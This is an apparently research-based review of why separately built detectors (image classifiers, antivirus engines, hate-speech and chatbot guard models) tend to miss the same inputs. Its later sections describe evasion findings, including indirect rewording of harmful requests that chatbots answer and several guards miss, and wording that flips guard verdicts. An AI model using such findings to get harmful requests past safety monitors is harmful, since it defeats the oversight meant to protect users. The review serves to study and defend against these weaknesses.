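All these networks learned from labelled examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features would be as useful to networks trained without labels. They tried three such kinds of training: matching two versions of the same picture, filling in hidden parts of a picture, and removing added noise. They then added a simple classifier to each trained network and measured its accuracy as a share of what the same training achieved on the original photographs.

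On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79.1% of the original accuracy under every kind of training, while non-robust features from a network trained with labels kept as little as 30.7%. The researchers conclude that such non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. This narrows the claim of Ilyas and his co-authors but doesn't refute it, because networks trained with labels can still share these shortcuts.

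Transfer followed the same pattern. Altered images transferred well between three different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same. This suggests that a second detector may add more if it differs in training method than if it differs in architecture. All three designs were convolutional, though, so architecture may still matter. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, reports that images altered to make an ordinary convolutional network see a chosen false class rarely had the same effect on transformers, a different family of designs. This suggests that the two families rely on largely different features.

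Models can also share a fragile cue but use it differently. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) found that a second network usually gave the same wrong answer to an altered image as the first. But in one test, about 20% of the images produced a different wrong answer, even though the two networks had the same design and starting weights. They argue that an altered cat picture can contain some cues for "dog" and some for "frog", and that each network gives these cues different importance.

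The difference between two wrong labels often doesn't matter for a detector. If the detector only has to decide whether a picture shows a cat, "dog" and "frog" are both misses. Experiments that count only identical wrong answers can therefore underestimate how often two detectors would miss the same input.

### Crowded networks

Recent work looks for the cause inside the network. A network often has to represent more features than it has internal dimensions, so it gives them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Raising one feature then slightly changes the reading of others. With $a_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ for its direction, which has length 1, the reading of feature $j$ is

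$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

This sum, called interference, is usually small because few features are active at once. But if 20 unrelated features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.3, raising all 20 by only 0.1 raises the reading of $j$ by 20 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6, even though $j$ itself has not changed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small artificial networks became easier to fool as they packed in more features (superposition), and that adversarial training reduced this packing. They suggest that the mislabelled photographs worked as training data because the alterations activated interfering combinations of useful features. Their evidence from a real image network is indirect, since nobody can yet measure or control its superposition, and they say that superposition may not be the only cause.

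Interference would explain transfer if separate networks packed their features in the same way. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with small networks that had fewer dimensions than classes. They varied how strongly features occurred together in the training data and compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data.

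| Features in the training data | How similarly the networks arranged them | Altered inputs that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Hardly at all | 5% |
| Linked in pairs | Partly | 33% |
| All linked in one overall pattern | Almost identically | 98% |

Training pushes a network to keep features that often occur together from interfering with each other. The more features are linked in this way, the fewer arrangements achieve this, so networks that trained separately settled on the same one. In this account, a cue's fragility depends on how much room the network has to keep it separate from other cues, so the same cue could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

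The case is weaker for real image networks, although those that Stevinson and colleagues trained from different starting points developed similar interference. When a network had only two dimensions for ten classes, interference predicted how an alteration would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. But that network classified only 58.7% of normal photographs correctly, and with ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16. The researchers say that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary, and may matter less in networks with spare capacity.

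Networks don't need identical internals to share a weakness. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a simple proof. Let one network compute $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input and $w$ is a list of weights. Let a second network use the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The two $Q$s cancel, so the networks always give the same output, and any change to the input affects both equally. But if someone adds a change $\delta$ directly to each internal representation, the outputs move by

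$$w \cdot \delta \quad \text{and} \quad w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

If $Q$ is a random rotation of 512 dimensions, the best internal change for the first network typically has about 4% as much effect on the second, and is equally likely to push the second network's output in the right or wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten image networks that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the images that were tuned against one network worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others, while changes to internal representations mostly failed to carry over. They report a similar contrast in language models. People who try to evade a detector usually control only its input, so a difference in internal representations is weak evidence that two detectors will miss different things.

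### What this means for text and files

The argument of Ilyas and his co-authors could apply beyond images. Malware and spam classifiers also learn whatever predicts the label, and some of what they learn may be easy to reverse without affecting what a file or message does. The best direct evidence comes from Android apps in the DREBIN dataset. Tramèr and colleagues used a balanced selection with 1,000 features per app and limited each change to ten features. For 89% of apps, they found at least one change that fooled a neural network. They found an average of 42 separate changes per app that did so, of which 22 also fooled a second network. Changing ten features at random did not raise the error rate, so the effect depended on which features changed. The researchers didn't check that every altered app would still work, so the number of practical evasions may be much lower.

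The percentages from photographs shouldn't be applied to text or files, where an evader has much less freedom to make small changes. The mislabelling experiments also used only images. Without an equivalent test on text or malware, it's hard to tell whether a change that gets past several detectors reverses a cue they all learned or exploits some other weakness they share.

Training detectors on separate data may help less than a buyer would expect. If two suppliers collect different examples of the same spam, the same fragile cues will predict the label in both collections. Szegedy and colleagues trained digit networks on separate data, and the networks still made some of the same mistakes. Data in which different cues predict the label should help more than extra examples of the same kind.

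Detectors that learn in a different way are also promising but unproven outside images. Probability-based and trained AI-text detectors failed in different ways on the author imitations that Gao and colleagues used, but neither type reliably caught what the other missed.

If the shared weakness is a fragile cue, the input still contains other evidence that a detector can learn to use. The retrained spam and phishing filters recovered much of what they had lost. In the image tests, adversarial training raised accuracy under small changes from 3.7% to 83.2%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 94.1% to 87.8%. A detector that stops using fragile cues may therefore make more mistakes on unaltered inputs, where those cues had helped it.

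## Shared engines and shared labels in malware detection

Separately built detectors can resemble each other because they learn from similar data. Antivirus products are often linked more directly, because many companies license another company's engine, the component that decides whether a file is malicious. VirusTotal, a website that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, therefore provides far fewer than 70 independent verdicts.

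### Licensed engines and copied verdicts

Joyce, Raff and colleagues (2023), in *MalDICT*, looked for links among 90 antivirus products. They identified products that named malware in very similar formats, then checked each suspected pair against public information. Eleven products used Bitdefender's engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology. ZoneAlarm had previously used Kaspersky's engine, and some companies, including McAfee, had more than one product on VirusTotal. The researchers could confirm only publicly known links, so there may be others based on private agreements.

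Products also copy each other's verdicts, which has a different effect on joint misses. The table uses invented figures to compare two products, A and B, on 1,000 malicious files.

| Relationship | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Same licensed engine, plus separate additions | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.44 |
| B copies everything A flags | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.30 |

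In the second row, the licensed engine misses 200 files, and each company's own additions catch half of them. If the additions work independently, a quarter of the 200 get past both products. In the third row, B would have missed 100 files without copying from A, but now misses only the 10 that A also missed. Copying raises the correlation but adds no joint misses. However, it makes A redundant for anyone who already runs B, and any mistake A makes about a harmless file now appears to have the support of two products.

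Licensing and copying can be hard to tell apart from the outside. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022), which concerns scanners of web addresses, suggests looking at timing. Two scanners that use similar features should show similar trends in their verdicts, while a scanner that copies another should show the same trend after a delay. But a delay doesn't prove copying, because the verdicts would also lag if a company updated its scanner slowly.

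In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues used timing data from 65 engines that rescanned 14,423 files every day for more than a year. They concluded that some groups of engines were so strongly correlated that researchers shouldn't treat them as independent. According to *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022), Zhu's team identified five such groups and found that copying was widespread in the industry.

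### How many independent opinions

Joyce, Raff and Nicholas wanted to know whether direct links such as licensing and copying could account for all the agreement between engines. They used 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016, covering 93 engines. For each pair, they calculated the share of files on which both engines gave the same verdict. They then tried to rebuild these figures from a few components, each of which assigns every engine a number that can't be negative. If $r_{k,i}$ is the number that component $k$ assigns to engine $i$, then

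$$\text{agreement}(i,j) \approx \sum_k r_{k,i}\, r_{k,j}$$

A component with high numbers for only two engines represents a link between them. Sixteen components accounted for 60.6% of the agreement, and the researchers concluded that direct links explain less than the industry had assumed.

The 60.6% doesn't measure how much agreement licensing and copying cause, because it can include agreement that accurate engines reach by chance. If all the files are malicious and every engine independently catches 90% of them, any two engines will agree on 82% of the files. A single component that gives every engine a value of 0.906 reproduces this agreement, since 0.906² is about 0.82. The method would then attribute all the agreement to direct links that don't exist.

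The same study gives better evidence that relationships between engines change. Average agreement rose from 0.577 to 0.679 between January and February 2009, when 14 engines left VirusTotal, but it also swung sharply while the set of engines stayed the same. Two products that made different mistakes one year may therefore make similar ones the next.

Even a modest correlation greatly reduces the value of a large number of votes. If $n$ products have equally variable verdicts and an average correlation of $\bar r$, their average verdict is as variable as that of

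$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar r}$$

independent products. For 70 products, that is about 9 at an average correlation of 0.1 and about 3 at 0.3. These correlations are only illustrations, and the formula measures how much an average of votes fluctuates, not how many files get past every product. By contrast, if 11 products were exact copies of one engine and the other 59 were independent, there would still be 60 separate opinions. The publicly known links matter less than a weak correlation across the whole industry would.

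A second product can still help. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) describe an earlier test of 32 products on 1,599 malicious files that they had collected over 178 days. The test pointed to significant gains from using more than one product. The test is old, and it used only the products' signature engines, which look for patterns from known malware.

### Labels made from antivirus verdicts

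Antivirus verdicts also shape detectors that use no antivirus engine. Analysing one file by hand can take hours, so researchers who need millions of labelled files usually take the labels from VirusTotal. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 academic papers that used the service. Of these, 50 counted a file as malicious if even one product flagged it, and 104 relied on a single scan of each file.

A higher threshold helps only if the votes are independent. Suppose researchers require five votes, and 12 products flag a harmless file. If nine of them use the same licensed engine, one engine's mistake accounts for nine of the votes, and the 12 votes represent only four opinions. In *ClarAVy*, Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025) present a tool for identifying a file's malware type that counts related products as one vote when they give the file the same description. They caution that other causes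 of correlation remain poorly understood, so the tool can't correct for all of it.

Two classifiers that learn from such labels can inherit the same blind spot, even if their developers have never met. If every antivirus product misses a certain kind of malware, those files enter the training data as harmless, and both classifiers learn to let them through. The usual test won't reveal the problem, because the test labels come from the same products. Say that 10% of malware never gets enough votes to count as malicious. A classifier misses 5% of the malware that does and 80% of the malware that doesn't. Its published miss rate will be 5%, but its real one is

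$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 12.5\%$$

### Malware that every product missed at first

It's hard to study files that every product misses, because someone first has to discover that they are malicious. To get around this, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, collected files on the day each first reached VirusTotal, between September 2023 and December 2024, and recorded the products' initial verdicts. They then labeled the files using scans from at least 30 days later. A file counted as malicious if at least five products with no known relationship flagged it, and as harmless if none did. They discarded the rest.

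No product at first flagged 6,315 of the malicious files. The researchers set these aside as a "challenge set". They then trained a classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on 2.6 million other files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on 606,000 from the next 12. This setup provides a natural experiment on whether detectors miss the same files, because the researchers built the classifier separately from the products and nobody had tuned the challenge files against it.

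| Malicious files in the test | Malicious share of all files | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal test set | 50% | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| Challenge set | 2% | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |

The classifier also did worse on the challenge files. It rated a random harmless file as more suspicious than a random malicious one 0.31% of the time on the normal test set and 4.58% of the time with the challenge files.

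The last column exaggerates the difference. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious, and the area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision as the classifier catches more and more of the malware. Precision depends on how rare the malware is. With $\pi$ for the malicious share of all files, $c$ for the share of malware caught and $x$ for the false-positive rate,

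$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi)\,x}$$

A classifier that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files would have a precision of 98.9% on the normal test set, where half the files are malicious. The challenge test used the same 303,000 harmless files, so the classifier would still raise 3,030 false alarms, but it would make only about 5,680 correct detections. Its precision would fall to 65%, although it still catches 90% of malware.

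Results for individual file types show how misleading this can be. On the challenge set, a classifier trained only on PDF files had an area of 0.7841, compared with 0.4651 for one trained only on 64-bit Windows programs, even though the PDF classifier had a lower AUROC (0.9066 against 0.9503). Malicious files made up about 12% of the PDF test but only 1.3% of the Windows test.

However, rarity can't explain the whole fall to 0.5722. The researchers also tested the main classifier on 2,709 malicious files from 75 malware families (groups of files built from the same source code) that were absent from its training data. These files were even rarer than the challenge files, at only 0.9% of their test set, but the area was still 0.8992. The challenge files must therefore have been harder for the classifier to recognise than malware from entirely new families. Rarity's exact share of the fall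 can't be determined, because rarity lowers a weak classifier's precision more than a strong one's.

### Common features, inherited labels or hard files

One explanation is that the classifier and the antivirus products look for similar evidence. The classifier examines a file without running it, using features such as text strings, the frequency of each byte value and the details of any digital signature. Antivirus products also examine files in this way, so a file that looks ordinary by these features could get past both the classifier and the products. This is plausible, but EMBER2024 can't be used to test it because the dataset contains only the products' verdicts, not the features behind them.

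The training labels are another possible cause, since the classifier learned from the products' verdicts. Simple mislabelling is an unlikely explanation, though, because the labels came from the later scans. By then, at least five unrelated products had recognised the challenge files as malicious, so similar files in the training data were probably labelled correctly too.

The labels could have contributed less directly. Since the researchers kept the challenge files out of the training data, the classifier probably had very few examples of malware that every product had missed at first, which may partly explain why it performed poorly. Training on half the challenge files and testing on the other half would help settle this.

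Finally, the files may just be hard to detect because little in them distinguishes them from harmless software until they run. This explanation is supported by the fact that the classifier still did poorly despite having an advantage over the products. Many of the challenge files came from the same 52 weeks as the training data, so the classifier had often been trained on malware and verdicts that appeared after the products first tried to detect the files.

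Difficulty is also only part of the explanation. With an AUROC of 0.9542, the classifier still ranked most challenge files above most harmless ones, so the challenge files must have contained some evidence that they were malicious. The results for the 256 Android apps in the challenge set depended heavily on the training data. A classifier trained only on Android apps had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.2374, while the one trained on all file types had 0.7644 on the same apps. The Android-only classifier had the higher AUROC, so its low precision-recall area may come from a small group of harmless apps that it scored very high.

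A mix of difficult files and gaps in the training data fits the results better than copied mistakes do. The results can't rule out a permanent blind spot, because a file entered the challenge set only if five unrelated products came to detect it. Malware that all the products kept missing would have been labeled harmless in the dataset.

### Evasions that beat one classifier but not the leading products

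The challenge files got past every product on VirusTotal and were also hard for a separate classifier to detect. Files tuned against one classifier can give quite different results. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used several automated tools to alter Windows malware. Some of the tools tuned their changes on an older EMBER classifier, trained on data from 2018, and others on different classifiers.

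The older classifier had flagged 18,750 of the 44,607 original files in a collection sorted by malware family, and 98.4% of those evaded it after alteration. In a second collection, sorted by type of malware, the figure was 92.2%. For each file, Košťál and Jureček kept the altered version that did best against this classifier, so these are success rates for the best of several attempts.

The changes tuned on the older classifier mostly failed against commercial products, particularly ten leading ones that the researchers chose from an independent evaluation. Changes tuned on other classifiers generally did better, though most of the leading products still resisted them well. Some less prominent products on VirusTotal were much more vulnerable.

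The older classifier's weakness helps explain why evading it did so little to help a file evade other detectors. It caught only 42.1% of the unaltered malware in the first collection, while the EMBER2024 classifier caught 97.6%. The older classifier seems not to have used much of the evidence that newer detectors use, so a file could evade it without changing that evidence. Similarly, Nakkiran's images exploited the flaws of a single network and failed on others.

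Some changes caused a detector they weren't tuned on to flag files it had previously missed. The older classifier had missed 25,857 files in the first collection but flagged 3,001 of them after alteration, all from tools that had tuned their changes on another classifier. An earlier study that Košťál and Jureček review also found little transfer. The changes in that study evaded the older EMBER classifier 53.84% of the time but evaded commercial products only 2.31% of the time on average, a lower rate than for changes not tuned on any detector.

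The experiment doesn't establish why changes tuned on other classifiers transferred better, because the tools differed both in how they altered files and in which classifier they targeted. Košťál and Jureček also didn't check that the altered files still worked, so some of the apparent evasions may have been broken programs. Companies may also configure their products differently on VirusTotal than on customers' computers, where a product may be able to watch what a program does when it runs.

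### Changed Android apps across many engines

In *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how a wide range of engines react to the same changes. They made about 179,000 altered versions of 23,184 Android apps, both malicious and harmless, and collected 971,000 VirusTotal reports on them over a month. They chose the changes to find out which features the engines rely on and didn't tune them on any engine, so the results don't measure whether evading one engine carries over to others.

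One experiment applied three simple changes to each app. Among engines that had flagged at least 2,000 of the originals, the average share of detections lost ranged from 0.2% to 78.6%. Products with known links lost similar shares to each other. Kaspersky lost 1.4% of its detections, and ZoneAlarm, which formerly used Kaspersky's engine, lost 1.3%. Two products from another company lost 73.1% and 73.7%.

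Two products can have similar rates even if they stopped flagging different apps. Kaspersky and ZoneAlarm each stopped flagging so few that there might be no overlap at all. The other pair must overlap more. If each product's rate on the apps that both had originally flagged matched its overall rate, the Fréchet bounds put the overlap between 46.8% and 73.1% of those apps.

The engines that lost the most appear to have relied heavily on recognising exact copies of known files. Such a detector fails on almost any altered file, even if the change does little to disguise it. Two such detectors will tend to fail together, even if they share no code or data, because both need an exact match.

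Many of the losses were temporary. When the researchers requested new scans, the share of detections that engines lost fell from 31.4% to 15.4% under the first change, from 25.4% to 12.8% under the second, and from 24.2% to 23.3% under the third. A study that scans each file only once could therefore report far more carry-over than a user would face a few weeks later.

In a separate experiment, another kind of change caused nine products to lose at least 90% of their detections, while three others began to flag more than 96% of the apps they had previously classified as harmless. The change itself, rather than malicious code, triggered many of the new flags. Pairing a product from each group would let few malicious apps with this change past both, but it would also block many legitimate apps with the same change.

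Some of the altered apps could not have run on an ordinary phone, so not every lost detection was an evasion. Failing to flag a broken, harmless app isn't necessarily an error.

### When malware evasion carries over

How far an evasion carries over depends largely on what the detectors have in common. In *MAB-MALWARE*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) found that evasions transferred more between two commercial engines that relied on a common file feature, and transferred little between research classifiers and commercial products. In the DREBIN experiments on Android malware, evasions also transferred more between classifiers that weighed features in similar ways. Two products with different names but the same engine are an extreme case, because a change that defeats the engine defeats both products unless one company's own additions catch it.

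Evasion is much less likely to carry over from a weak research classifier to a leading product, which usually draws on evidence that the classifier doesn't use. A high evasion rate against a public classifier is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an organisation that runs commercial software. But the products' resistance to those files is also limited evidence of safety, since nobody tuned the files against the products.

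An organisation choosing a second product should therefore ask which engine it uses and whether it examines different evidence, such as a program's behaviour as well as its file. The engine licence and the verdicts may later change, so the organisation would need to periodically repeat any comparison of what the products miss.

Shared information can also help defenders. Every file in EMBER2024's challenge set got past all the products on the first scan, but at least five unrelated products flagged each one on a later scan. Once one company identifies a malicious file, others can update their own products to detect it, by copying the verdict if necessary. A shared miss is therefore most dangerous before anyone has recognised the file.

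## Shared definitions, datasets and base models in content-safety filters

Two antivirus products can share a whole engine. Filters for hate speech, toxicity and harmful requests to chatbots can share less visible parts: a definition of what to block, a set of labelled examples, or a language model that another company trained. Every filter that depends on one of these parts can inherit its gaps.

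### How filters inherit a gap

A developer usually starts with a written policy that lists the kinds of content to block. People or language models label examples according to the policy, and the developer trains a classifier on the labeled examples. Many current filters are guard models, which are existing language models trained further on such examples. Before the model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into words, pieces of words or characters.

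As an invented example, suppose a film website publishes a policy against spoilers, and two companies use it to build spoiler filters.

| Step | Gap | What both filters may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Covers films but not television series | Posts that give away the end of a series |
| Labelled examples | Nearly every spoiler contains the word "ending" | Spoilers that avoid the word |
| Base model | Learned from very little Polish text | Spoilers in Polish |
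| Tokenizer | Replaces unfamiliar names with one "unknown" symbol | Spoilers that depend on who the murderer is |

If both companies also test their filters on the website's labelled posts, neither will notice that television series are missing.

Real filters inherit policies in much the same way. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) adopted an existing list of risks because a new one could introduce its own biases and inconsistencies, though users can add categories. Meta's Llama Guard 3 follows categories from the industry consortium MLCommons. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers train and test the Llama Guard models within a single policy. Such tests can't reveal what the policy leaves out.

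Datasets also pass from one guard to another. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes a guard whose training data covers 17 languages and includes machine translations of WildGuardMix, the English dataset behind the earlier guard WildGuard. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), PolyGuard's developers also automatically converted WildGuard's categories into Llama Guard's. One version of PolyGuard combines WildGuard's data, Llama Guard's definitions and a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Translation can carry gaps in a dataset into new languages. *SEA-Guard* (2026) notes that translated data often leaves out sensitive local topics in Southeast Asia.

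Some filters also share a base model. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists Llama 3.1 8B as the base of both Llama Guard 3 8B and an 8B guard that reasons before giving a verdict.

### Early tests of hate-speech filters

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven hate-speech models from earlier papers. Four designs trained on the same Wikipedia comments had F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.87 (out of 1). But no model scored above 0.51 on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. One dataset covered personal attacks and another covered racism and sexism, so the models had learned different definitions. The researchers concluded that the data and labelling criteria mattered more than the model's design.

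They also altered hateful texts in six ways, by changing words, changing word boundaries or adding words. They didn't tune the changes on the models' verdicts, so the results show shared weaknesses rather than transfer. One alteration reduced the F1 score for hate speech to 0.01 or less in all five models that read whole words. The scores of the two models that read characters fell from 0.75 to 0.54 and 0.56. Retraining on altered texts restored the character-based models to about 0.75 but left the word-based ones at 0.02 or below. The altered texts still contained the evidence of hate speech, but splitting them into words discarded it before the word-based models could use it.

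Reading characters wasn't always an advantage. Another alteration cut the character-based models' scores to 0.48 and 0.50, while one of the word-based models fell only from 0.50 to 0.48.

Current language models generally split an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces instead of discarding it, so this exact failure is less likely today. Guards built on the same base model usually also share its tokenizer, but no published test appears to measure how much this adds to the harmful content they all miss.

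*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) used 3,728 short test cases of 29 types to look for specific weaknesses in four filters. Two were commercial, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and two were versions of the language model BERT that the researchers had trained on different collections of tweets. All four wrongly flagged most harmless uses of slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Three also flagged most posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

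The two BERT models had different weaknesses even though they shared a base model and differed only in their training data. On test cases that differed only in the group they named, the first model was right 35% of the time for women and 71% for disabled people. The second was right 52% of the time for women but only 37% for disabled people.

### Implicit hate, other languages and AI agents

Commercial services can also share a weakness. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services on the same posts in 2024. The table compares the services' results on a set of explicit hate speech and a partly machine-written set of implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs or threats.

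| Service | Explicit hate missed | Implicit hate missed | Harmless posts flagged in the implicit set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | about 54% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate on implicit hate as 33.2%, but its accuracy and false-positive rate on the same balanced set imply about 54%.

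Hartmann and colleagues don't report joint misses, but the Fréchet bounds imply that at least 39.3% of the implicit hate must have got past both Microsoft and Perspective. A likely reason is that the services often relied on words that name a group, which implicit hate can avoid. Thresholds also contributed. Perspective had an AUROC of 0.83 on this set, so a lower threshold would have caught much more hate but raised more false alarms.

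Language can produce similar gaps. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper from the developers of a guardrail platform, compares guards' F1 scores on chatbot responses in nine named languages. Arabic was the weakest language for five guards, including Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard. WildGuard fell from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic, while PolyGuard scored 77.7 in English and 77.2 in Arabic. Translating the training data seems to have closed a gap that PolyGuard might otherwise have inherited. The comparison may favor PolyGuard because its developers made the test. It is also weak evidence of how guards handle local topics, and *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that models still struggle with culturally specific risks in Southeast Asia.

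The clearest shared gap is in a task most guards weren't built for. *HINTBench* (2026) tested guards on records of AI agents' actions in which danger arose without any attacker. Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each caught between 0.25% and 10.5% of the unsafe records. Even if no two of them caught the same record, all three missed nearly 79%. They have different developers and base models, but all three were designed to judge content. Another family of guards, AgentDoG, caught 91% to 96% of the unsafe records from only the first part of each, so that part did contain evidence of danger, although AgentDoG also wrongly flagged many safe records.

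### Indirect wording

Most of these studies report each filter's misses separately. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, also counted the misses that filters shared. The study compared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks. Language-model judges checked that the purpose stayed the same across versions, and two people confirmed this for nearly all of a sample of 100. Each filter's threshold let it flag 1% of ordinary chatbot requests.

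All four guards flagged fewer requests as the wording became less explicit. Between the blunt and indirect versions, the share flagged fell from 94% to 15% for Llama Guard 3, from 99% to 40% for Qwen3Guard, from 99% to 54% for WildGuard and from 76% to 59% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

Karne then looked at 344 requests that a chatbot refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Llama Guard 3 missed 321 of these, Qwen3Guard 245, WildGuard 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard 153. The table gives the joint misses for each pair of filters.

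| Pair | Both missed | Expected if independent | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and Qwen3Guard | 166 | 126 | 177 |
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 108 | 79 | 153 |
| Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 121 | 109 | 153 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 240 | 229 | 245 |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 175 | 165 | 177 |
| Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 144 | 143 | 153 |

The errors of WildGuard and Qwen3Guard had a correlation of about 0.51. Qwen3Guard caught only 11 of the 177 requests that WildGuard missed, compared with about 51 if their misses had been independent. Llama Guard 3 added little to any pair, mainly because it missed nearly everything. The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard may understate its overlap with the others, because 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs and random variation tends to weaken a measured correlation.

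The excess was smaller when Karne tightened the thresholds so that each pair of filters together flagged at most 1% of ordinary requests. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard then both missed 203 requests, compared with an expected 180. The 344 requests are also a selected group, so these correlations may not apply to harmful requests in general.

The four guards came from different organisations and had different base models, so their overlap needs another explanation. Karne argues that guards treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this in Qwen3Guard, he calculated the average difference in its internal activations between indirect and blunt versions of a request. He then added that difference to the guard's activations as it read other indirect requests, leaving their text unchanged. Among indirect requests that the chatbot answered, the share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A difference calculated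 from harmless requests raised it to 96%, so much of the effect came from bluntness itself.

Training data can weaken this association. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, and it then caught 98% of the held-out harmful indirect requests that the chatbot answered, up from 24%. But it flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests, apparently because the training data contained indirect wording only in harmful examples. When he added harmless requests in all three wordings, false alarms on indirect requests fell to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful ones. However, it flagged more harmless requests with alarming words (9.4%, up from 0.4%).

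Training on a popular dataset can also create a new weakness. OR-Bench contains safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, which developers can use to reduce false alarms. Karne added some of them to the training data for a version of the guard trained on the harmful requests in their original wording. The share of indirect harmful requests it caught fell from 42% to 4%. Developers who use the same prompts in this way could give their guards the same weakness.

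### Whether related guards share more misses

Shared training data probably matters, but the evidence is indirect. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied a style of wording found almost entirely in the harmless examples of two popular datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. They added this wording to 282 harmful responses and counted how many verdicts changed from harmful to harmless. As a control, they added other sentences.

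| Guard | Training data | Verdicts changed by the wording | Changed by other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Aegis2 includes 5,200 safe responses added to make the wording more varied, which may explain why the last two guards were less affected. GuardReasoner 8B and the Llama Nemotron guard were not equally vulnerable, even though both have Llama base models. But the guards also differ in size and training method, and smaller guards were generally more vulnerable.

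A shared weakness makes guards more likely to miss the same responses, but Feng and colleagues don't report which responses fooled more than one guard. The first three percentages add up to only 75.4%, so the wording could in principle have changed each guard's verdict on a different set of responses.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of a shared base model or shared training data on how often guards miss the same inputs. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) names both as sources of correlated errors but doesn't test guards. Researchers could test this directly by training several guards, varying only the base model in some comparisons and only the data in others. They would then set the guards to equal false-positive rates and count the harmful inputs that guards miss in common. Karne's results suggest that even unrelated guards might miss many of the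 same inputs in such a test, so researchers would need to measure how much a shared base model or dataset adds to that overlap.

### When filters disagree

Content-safety filters often disagree despite sharing so much. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) compares four classifiers on the same chatbot responses to four benchmarks. In 22 of the 24 pairwise comparisons, kappa was below 0.2, meaning agreement was little better than chance. The researchers suggest that the two higher figures, 0.33 and 0.38, reflect shared training data or similar architectures, but they didn't test this.

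Much of the disagreement arose simply because each of the four classifiers detected something different: refusals, toxic language, hate speech, or successful answers to harmful requests. A polite answer to a dangerous question can be harmful without being toxic, so two classifiers can disagree about it and both be correct by their own definitions.

Filters with closer definitions agree more, particularly on clear cases. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 agreed on 93% of 200 responses to plainly harmful requests, with a kappa of 0.84. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), their kappa was 0.66, and each was more sensitive to some kinds of harm than others. In *MUSE* (2026), WildGuard and a judge agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 responses to direct requests, but on only 78% of 290 responses from longer conversations designed to draw out harmful answers.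 Most of the disputed responses complied only partly, often within a fictional story.

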